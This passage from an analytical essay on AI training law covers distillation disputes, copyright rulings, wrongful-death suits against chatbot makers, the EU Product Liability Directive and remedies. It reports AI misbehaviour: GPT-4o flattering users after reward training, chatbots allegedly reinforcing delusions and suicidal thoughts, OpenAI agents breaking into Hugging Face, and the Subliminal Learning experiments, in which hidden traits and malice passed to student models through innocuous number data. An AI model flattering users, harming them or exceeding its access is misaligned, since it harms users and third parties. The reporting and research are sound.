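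The lobbying has not always worked. British ministers dropped their plan for a new copyright exception in March 2026, although they want the growth that O'Donovan promises. In France, a bill to make AI firms pay for cultural content was due back in the National Assembly in November, and Google arranged a Paris event for MPs and the creative sector a few days later, according to La Lettre's *Google lobbies against making AI firms pay for cultural content* (2026). The pressure has had more effect in data protection, since both the European Commission and the member states' governments now back an article in the Digital Omnibus to ease AI training.

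### Enforcement against large firms

No leading AI developer has received an American deletion order. Company size alone doesn't explain this, because WW and Rite Aid both received such orders and neither was small. Their models were cheap, however, so economic interest explains the pattern well. Proportionality explains it well too, since the wrongly obtained photos were a much larger share of Everalbum's data than any one group's posts are of a chatbot's training data.

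European fines show a similar pattern. PPC Land reports that regulators have announced €7.1 billion in GDPR fines since 2018, and that nearly 40% of that sum has been annulled in court or is being contested. The campaign group noyb says that Ireland has collected only 0.6% of the fines it issued. In March 2026 a Luxembourg court struck down a €746 million fine against Amazon because the regulator had not assessed whether the company was negligent, although the court agreed that Amazon had broken the law.

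These figures exaggerate any leniency towards large firms. A shop fined €5,000 pays because a lawyer would cost more, while a company fined €746 million will appeal. Contested fines would therefore be large even if every judge were neutral. But the delay from appeals still benefits the firms that can afford to litigate.

### Training on books and training on Claude

Developers also complain when other companies train on their work. In *distillation*, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Taipei Times (2026) reports that OpenAI, in a memo to a congressional committee, accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American capabilities.

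OpenAI had told the Munich court that its models contain no songs, only patterns learned from all their training data. It can consistently say this and also accuse DeepSeek of taking its capabilities, because a model can learn an ability from text without storing the text. But a songwriter whose songs helped train ChatGPT could also accuse OpenAI of free-riding. OpenAI's complaint resembles a market dilution claim, because it objects that a rival learned from its outputs and now competes with it, whether or not the rival's model repeats any of them.

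Copyright probably helps OpenAI even less than it helps the songwriter, because AI outputs may not be copyrightable at all (Karim 2026, *Stealing the mind of a machine*). So Anthropic relies on its terms of service and its ban on access from China. It also calls distillation a legitimate method in general, and says that copied models may lack safeguards against uses such as bioweapons, an argument that has no equivalent for novels.

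So the positions are consistent if the wrong is in how a company got the data. But Anthropic also calls the resulting models "illicitly distilled", which relies on the origin link. Judge Alsup did not apply that link to Anthropic's pirated books, so a company that likes his ruling should find it hard to argue that fraudulent accounts make a rival's model illicit.

Contract explains part of the difference in bargaining strength. Anyone who opens a Claude account has to accept Anthropic's terms, whereas the operator of a crawler that copies a novelist's web page has usually not agreed to any. When independent musicians sued Google over training, it used its own terms as a defence, answering that they had given permission by uploading their videos to YouTube. The company that runs the platform writes the terms, and a claim or defence based on them does not depend on what the data contributed.

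The American government's positions are harder to reconcile as legal theory. A White House memo of April 2026 condemned foreign distillation because, according to ASIS International, cheap imitations undermine the US market. In September the Justice Department argued that competing outputs do not harm a newspaper's market in the relevant sense unless they copy its protected expression. The two positions are consistent as a policy of helping American AI companies, which is probably the best single piece of evidence that economic interest drives governments.

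### Rules that cost developers a lot

Courts have been less favorable to AI developers. OpenAI and Suno lost in Munich under rules that could require them to pay, retrain or withdraw a model. Judge Chhabria mocked the idea that an adverse ruling would stop the technology, reasoning that companies expecting to earn billions or even trillions of dollars from it would find a way to pay authors. He still ruled for Meta because the plaintiffs lacked evidence. Ross also lost, but its defeat did not directly cost the large developers anything.

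Some rules single out the largest firms. Search Engine Journal's *Google Claims AI Training Is Fair Use In New Governance Paper* reports that in June 2026 Britain's competition regulator required Google to let websites opt out of its AI search features and to credit publishers. Regulators also look at training inputs, against Google's advice. PYMNTS's *Courts Split on Whether AI Training Is Fair Use* (2026) gives California's Training Data Transparency Act as an example, though the disclosure it requires costs far less than licensing.

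Child-protection law makes no exception for large developers, and the Grok lawsuits target one of the richest in the world. Britain's tool offence is less clear evidence against the economic-interest claim, because the Home Office promised that it would not criminalise AI developers. Economic interest could explain that promise, but so could the fact that the offence punishes people for their purpose.

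Copyright owners have money at stake too. Law360's *Anthropic Pilfered Elvis Presley Songs To Train AI, Suit Says* describes a claim by the owners of 274 songs for nearly $50 million, or about $180,000 a song. That is above the usual maximum for wilful infringement, and the excess may reflect an allegation that Anthropic stripped out identifying information. Sony and Warner's music companies sued Anthropic in August. Owners of large catalogues gain most if training itself requires a licence, because they then need not show what any song contributed. EFF notes in *Search Engines, AI, And The Long Fight Over Fair Use* (2026) that copyright holders once called search engines infringement machines.

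If a developer's victory shows the influence of developers and its defeat shows the influence of record companies, no ruling could be evidence against the claim that economic interest explains the differences. The claim can be tested only if it predicts in advance which side's money will matter.

### How much each explanation accounts for

Economic interest might still explain the differences if courts favoured their own country's companies, but the rulings are weak evidence of that. Five of the six fit: American judges found that Anthropic and Meta had trained lawfully, an English judge held that the British company Stability's model was not an infringing copy, and a German court ruled twice against American developers. The exception is Ross, an American company that lost in an American court. If each ruling were a coin toss, at least five of the six would fit about one time in nine, and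 it is easy to find a pattern after seeing the results. The claimants' evidence explains the contrast between *GEMA* and *Getty* better than favouritism does.

Different protected interests explain the basic shape of the law. *Midler* and *Ferber* date from the 1980s, so a wish to protect AI developers cannot explain them. Ease of proof explains many copyright results, including Meta's victory and the weakness of Like Company's claim about training. It does not explain *Bartz*, where Alsup assumed the authors' facts were true and still held the training lawful.

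Constitutional limits explain most of the difference between American and British law on privately kept abuse images, and part of the difference on defamation. Economic interest does not explain these differences, because a strict rule would cost developers about as much in either country. It also does not explain *Anderegg*, in which the defendant was a user rather than a developer and the government lost.

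Economic interest largely explains which reforms governments have supported and which penalties they have pursued since ChatGPT appeared, but it explains little about how judges decide cases. New laws on voices and abuse images are strict where compliance is cheap, while the American brief, the retreat on deletion orders and the European training proposal all reduce the most expensive risks. The main counterexample is Britain's decision to drop its copyright exception.

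The *New York Times* case could test this better than any so far. Ease of proof favours the newspaper, at least on the memorised articles, because it has long passages that GPT-4 reproduced. Economic interest favours OpenAI, which is a leading developer, and the government has told the judge that a strict rule would harm the country. The judge's reasons would matter more than the result, because OpenAI could win on the ordinary argument that training is transformative. A ruling that relied on competition with foreign developers would be much stronger evidence for the claim.

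Researchers could test for influence on legislation by comparing successive drafts of the Digital Omnibus with the texts that developers sent to officials. Shared wording alone would prove little, since many people ask for similar things, so the researchers would need a control, such as the wording that noyb proposed. If lawmakers adopted a much larger share of developers' distinctive phrases than of noyb's, that would be good evidence of influence. A cheap method of removing one person's data from a large model would allow another test. If cost has protected large developers, deletion orders against them should follow soon after the method becomes available.

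## What the differences mean for liability when AI causes other harm

Most people harmed by AI will have no copyright or publicity claim. For example, a chatbot may give a patient dangerous advice about her medicine, a company may design a companion app that lonely teenagers find hard to leave, or an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself) may delete somebody's files. Under ordinary tort law, the person harmed usually has to prove both that something the company did wrong led to the output and that the output led to the injury.

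Training matters to the first step. A patient who sues for negligence has to point to a careless act, such as training on a forum full of bad medical advice, and show that the chatbot would otherwise have answered differently. Showing this for a single forum page is as hard as it is for a novelist to show what her book contributed. Product liability is easier to prove because it depends on whether the product was unsafe, not on whether the company was careless. But American claimants often have to show that a safer design was possible, and for a language model that may mean different training.

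A weaker form of the purpose link would help the patient most. Few companies design a chatbot to hurt people, but a company may adapt one to keep users talking when it can foresee that some will come to harm. The storage link helps only if the dangerous answer is a memorised passage. The origin link might apply to a developer that knowingly used dangerous data, though deleting the model would not compensate her. Resemblance is weak evidence, because an answer that looks like one forum post may depend as much on a thousand others. The market link is about lost sales, but an expert could use Judge Chhabria's method to compare the chatbot with a version trained without medical forums.

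### Deaths after conversations with chatbots

Relatives of people who died after long conversations with ChatGPT have sued OpenAI in California. According to MLex's *California litigation over chatbot safety*, the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, claim defective design, failure to warn and wrongful death. McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025) describes a similar suit over Zane Shamblin, who was 23. The plaintiffs blame his mental illness and suicide on ChatGPT after its upgrade to GPT-4o.

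In February 2026 a San Francisco court coordinated twelve such cases (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). The claimants allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents some of the claimants, announced three more suits in October, including one over the death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib.

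The claimants mostly base their cases on product design rather than training data. Tech Justice Law accuses OpenAI of building a product that exploits users' vulnerabilities to make them dependent on it, and its announcement does not mention training data. This approach is sensible because the families do not have to find the training document behind a reply. It also makes a free-speech defence harder. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of Megan Garcia's suit against Character.AI over her 14-year-old son's death to go ahead. The judge treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design, but not where they concerned the ideas expressed in the chats.

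Training can still be part of the design. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had caused GPT-4o to flatter users. It later explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. OpenAI could not have traced a flattering sentence to one rating, but a claimant may only need to trace the general behaviour to a decision about training, as OpenAI could.

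Judges have so far said little about causation. The California court decided only that the cases had enough in common for one court to manage them. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that a federal suit over a man who killed his mother and himself will go ahead. That ruling appears to concern the overlap with a similar suit in state court. The judge in Garcia only assumed that the allegations were true, and the parties later settled.

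Two arguments about causation are likely to matter at trial. OpenAI has responded to the Raine family that Adam had thought about suicide for years before he used ChatGPT, that he misused it, and that it told him to seek help more than 100 times. If he would have died without ChatGPT, it was not a but-for cause. American courts have also traditionally treated suicide as an independent act that breaks the chain of legal causation, with exceptions, including when the defendant's conduct caused the mental illness that led to the suicide. The families' allegations about delusions and dependency seem to fit that exception well.

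An expert could test the first causal step by replaying a conversation on two versions of the model. Suppose, to use invented figures, that the version before an upgrade gives an encouraging reply in 2 of 1,000 replays, and the version after it does so in 150. The chance that the upgrade was responsible for the reply the user received is roughly

(new rate − old rate) / new rate = (150 − 2) / 150 = 99%

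This assumes that the upgrade never prevented such replies. It is much better evidence than a novelist can usually get, because the family has the conversation and OpenAI has both models. But nobody can observe what would have happened to the user after a different reply, so the second step depends on medical evidence and on what the user wrote.

### The EU Product Liability Directive

The new EU Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) makes both steps easier to prove. According to the European Parliament, it applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 rules, but substantially modifying an AI system through an update counts as placing a new product on the market.

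The text published by the Council of the EU (2024) makes manufacturers liable without fault for defective products and expressly counts software and AI systems as products, whether users install them or access them through the cloud. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property not used exclusively for professional purposes, and the loss of private data.

It might cover a case like the American suit described in Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, in which parents allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medicine that kept their daughter alive.

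Suppose that Hanna Brandt, a fictional Austrian with epilepsy, subscribes in 2027 to a new health assistant. A pharmacy chain sells the assistant under its own name, using a Californian developer's model. Brandt asks how to stop taking her tablets, and the assistant tells her to halve the dose at once and stop within a week. She does so, has a seizure on the stairs and breaks her hip.

She can sue both companies. The chain counts as a manufacturer because it put its name on the product, and the developer counts as the manufacturer of a component. Each can be liable for the whole sum, and their terms of service cannot exclude that liability.

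Their best early argument is that Hanna is complaining about information, which the directive does not treat as a product. In 2021 the Court of Justice held that an Austrian newspaper was not a defective product even though it had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. The companies could say that a bad dosing schedule is much the same. Hanna could answer that a newspaper only prints advice, whereas the assistant generated it in response to her question. The directive's preamble also states that a manufacturer remains liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected, harmful behaviour. Her argument seems stronger, but no court has yet decided the point.

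She then has to show that the assistant was defective, meaning less safe than the public is entitled to expect. Patients foreseeably ask a health assistant about stopping medicine, and a label saying "not medical advice" cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. If her saved chat makes the claim plausible, the court must order the companies to disclose relevant evidence, such as safety tests, within proportionate limits and with protection for trade secrets. The court will presume that the assistant was defective if:

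- the companies fail to disclose the evidence
- the assistant broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, including a rule that required it to keep logs
- an obvious malfunction caused the injury in foreseeable use.

The court will presume that the defect caused her injury if the injury is of a kind typically consistent with the defect. In complex cases, if she would still find causation excessively difficult to prove after disclosure, she only has to show that the defect was a likely cause, without explaining how the AI works.

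The difference could decide her case. Suppose, using invented figures, that 4% of patients like her have a seizure in a given fortnight on their full dose, and 10% do if they cut it as she did. The chance that the advice caused her seizure is then (10 − 4) / 10, or 60%. Many European courts normally require a high degree of probability, so she would probably lose under the usual standard. Under the fallback, 60% should be enough unless the companies rebut the presumption, for instance by showing that she had stopped her tablets before she asked for advice.

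The court can also reduce her compensation if she was careless, perhaps because she ignored her doctor's warning. The companies can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect given the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, although member states may remove this "development risk" defence for some products. The defence would be weak here, since a tester could have discovered the defect by asking the assistant about stopping epilepsy medicine.

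Hanna does not have to identify which part of the training data produced the schedule, because the causal link she must prove is between the defect and her injury. The training data could matter again if she or the pharmacy chain brought a claim against a company that sold the developer a faulty medical dataset. A component can be intangible, but it has to be integrated into the product, and a court might hold that a dataset is mere information. The court would also have to decide whether training integrates data into a model, a question close to the one on which the Munich and London judges differed.

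### What the withdrawn directive would have covered

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, which would have applied to national claims based on fault. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission announced work programme including withdrawal of Artificial Intelligence liability directive* lists its main tools as court-ordered disclosure and a presumption of causation under certain conditions. That presumption would have linked a company's fault to its AI system's output, the step where training matters most.

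The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement" (Kroet, 2025, *EU Commission confirms ditching of AI liability and patents proposals*). The withdrawal became official in October 2025 (European Parliament, *AI liability directive*).

The withdrawal matters mainly for harms outside the Product Liability Directive, such as discrimination and purely financial loss. A family may have a claim under the directive if an AI agent deletes their only copies of their photographs, but not if it loses their savings. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes that JPMorgan leaves customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes. Companies cannot claim under the directive, because it protects only natural persons. When OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, the directive would not have helped Hugging Face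 even if it had been in force.

Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament want a new AI liability law, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger, for which the manufacturer has to pay. Her comparison better suits the existing EU directive, since a charger that burns down a house is an ordinary product liability case. But she also wants the new law to cover testing and development. That is a real gap, because the directive generally applies only once a company has put a product on the market or into service.

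Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replies that the AI Act is already a full rulebook. The Act lets regulators fine companies, but it doesn't compensate an injured person such as Hanna.

### Distillation and subliminal learning

Attribution methods already struggle when a developer trains its model directly on the material in question. With distillation, the original material is two steps away. If the developer of the new model (the student) can see the probabilities of the model it learns from (the teacher), the penalty for each word is

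−(q₁ log p₁ + q₂ log p₂ + …)

Here q₁, q₂ and so on are the teacher's probabilities for each possible next word, and p₁, p₂ and so on are the student's. The student learns more from each example than it would in ordinary training, which uses only the word the author wrote, because it also learns from the teacher's probabilities for the alternatives. A developer that sees only the teacher's text trains on it as if a person had written it.

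Suppose a teacher model learned a wrong dose from a patients' forum and then generated 200,000 medical answers to train a student model. The student's training data does not include the forum. To test whether the forum caused a dangerous answer from the student, an expert would have to retrain the teacher without the forum, generate the 200,000 answers again and retrain the student on them. If another company owns the teacher, the student's developer cannot disclose the teacher's training records because it doesn't have them.

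Distillation is also a problem for a simple copyright test that asks whether removing a work from the training data would change the output. In Liang and Lu's model, running a generator on its own outputs adds nothing new, so a student trained only on a teacher's outputs cannot produce anything beyond the teacher's range. If a novel was only in the teacher's training data, the test does not work on the student alone, and a court would have to apply it to the teacher and student together.

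*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that is harder still for the law. The researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano that it loved owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They discarded any output that was not a plain list of numbers in the required format, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on 10,000 of the remaining sequences. When asked for its favourite animal, the copy chose the owl 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. Copies trained on numbers from a model without the owl instruction showed no such change.

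In another experiment, the teacher was a model that had become malicious after the researchers fine-tuned it on insecure code. They also removed numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666, but the student still gave harmful answers to ordinary questions nearly 10% of the time, compared with less than 1% for the control models.

The effect depended on the teacher and student starting from the same or closely matched weights, and mostly disappeared when their base models differed. Cloud and colleagues prove that, if the two start from the same weights, a small enough training step on any of the teacher's outputs generally moves the student closer to the teacher and never moves it further away. Studies in 2026 also found harmful effects from training data that had passed safety screening.

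An expert inspecting those number sequences would find nothing about owls or malice, so resemblance between data and output is useless as evidence. Removing any one of the 10,000 sequences would presumably change almost nothing. But Cloud and colleagues could identify the cause very clearly by comparing the results with those from an ordinary teacher's numbers, because they changed the whole dataset at once and kept everything else the same.

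A developer that unknowingly trained on such data might raise the development risk defence. But that defence depends on whether anyone could have discovered the defect in the product, and the researchers found the student model's harmful answers by asking it questions. A developer that screened its data but barely tested the finished model should therefore not be able to rely on the defence.

### Remedies that do not require a single cause

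Presumptions like those in the Product Liability Directive are the easiest remedy to add to existing law. The main objection is that they make companies pay for harm they did not cause. If 100 patients have claims like Hanna's, each with a 60% chance that the advice caused the seizure, the companies would pay all 100 although they harmed only about 60. But if patients had to show a 90% chance, the 60 or so whom the companies harmed would get nothing. A court could instead award each patient 60% of her loss. The companies would then pay the right total, but the patients they harmed would get too little and the others would get money they were not owed.

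Duties to keep records help most with agents and retrieval. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) proposes an auditable record that runs from the source data through each inference and decision to the agent's action and its effect. If a purchasing agent orders 40,000 chairs instead of 400, such a record could show whether the agent misread an email or followed a hidden instruction from a fraudster. The main objection is that training records show what went into a model but not what each item did to it. Complete records of the number sequences would not have revealed the owl. Records of versions and training decisions are more useful because they let an expert repeat the relevant comparison.

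Hacker suggests strict liability modelled on Germany's medicines law, which makes a manufacturer liable even without fault if a medicine, used as intended, causes more harm than medical science considers acceptable. For AI, the developer or deployer would be liable when an output causes serious harm and the rate of false outputs exceeds a scientifically acceptable level. Deleting the model would be a last resort.

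The main objection is that somebody has to set that level, and people harmed by a system that meets it get no compensation. If regulators accepted one dangerous answer in 10,000 and an assistant answered two million questions about medicines a year, 200 dangerous answers would fall within the limit. Denying compensation in those cases is hard to reconcile with Hacker's rationale that a company should pay for the residual risks society allows it to create. Under strict liability, a patient would still have to prove that the output caused her injury. German medicines law presumes causation if the medicine was capable of causing the harm, and strict liability for AI would need a similar rule.

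A shared fund could compensate people without deciding which company or model caused the harm. The Product Liability Directive allows member states to set up such schemes when no company can be held liable or the liable one is insolvent, preferably without public money. The United States has long had a fund for vaccine injuries, financed by a tax on each dose. If an injury listed in the fund's table appears within a set time after vaccination, the claimant generally does not have to prove that the vaccine caused it.

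An AI fund would be harder to run than a vaccine fund, because a vaccine has a limited list of known side effects, while a chatbot can give bad advice on anything. The main objection is that careful companies would help pay for harm caused by careless ones, so each would have less reason to be careful. Legislators could reduce this problem by charging more to companies with worse safety records, but to do that fairly they would again need to know whose model had caused which harm.
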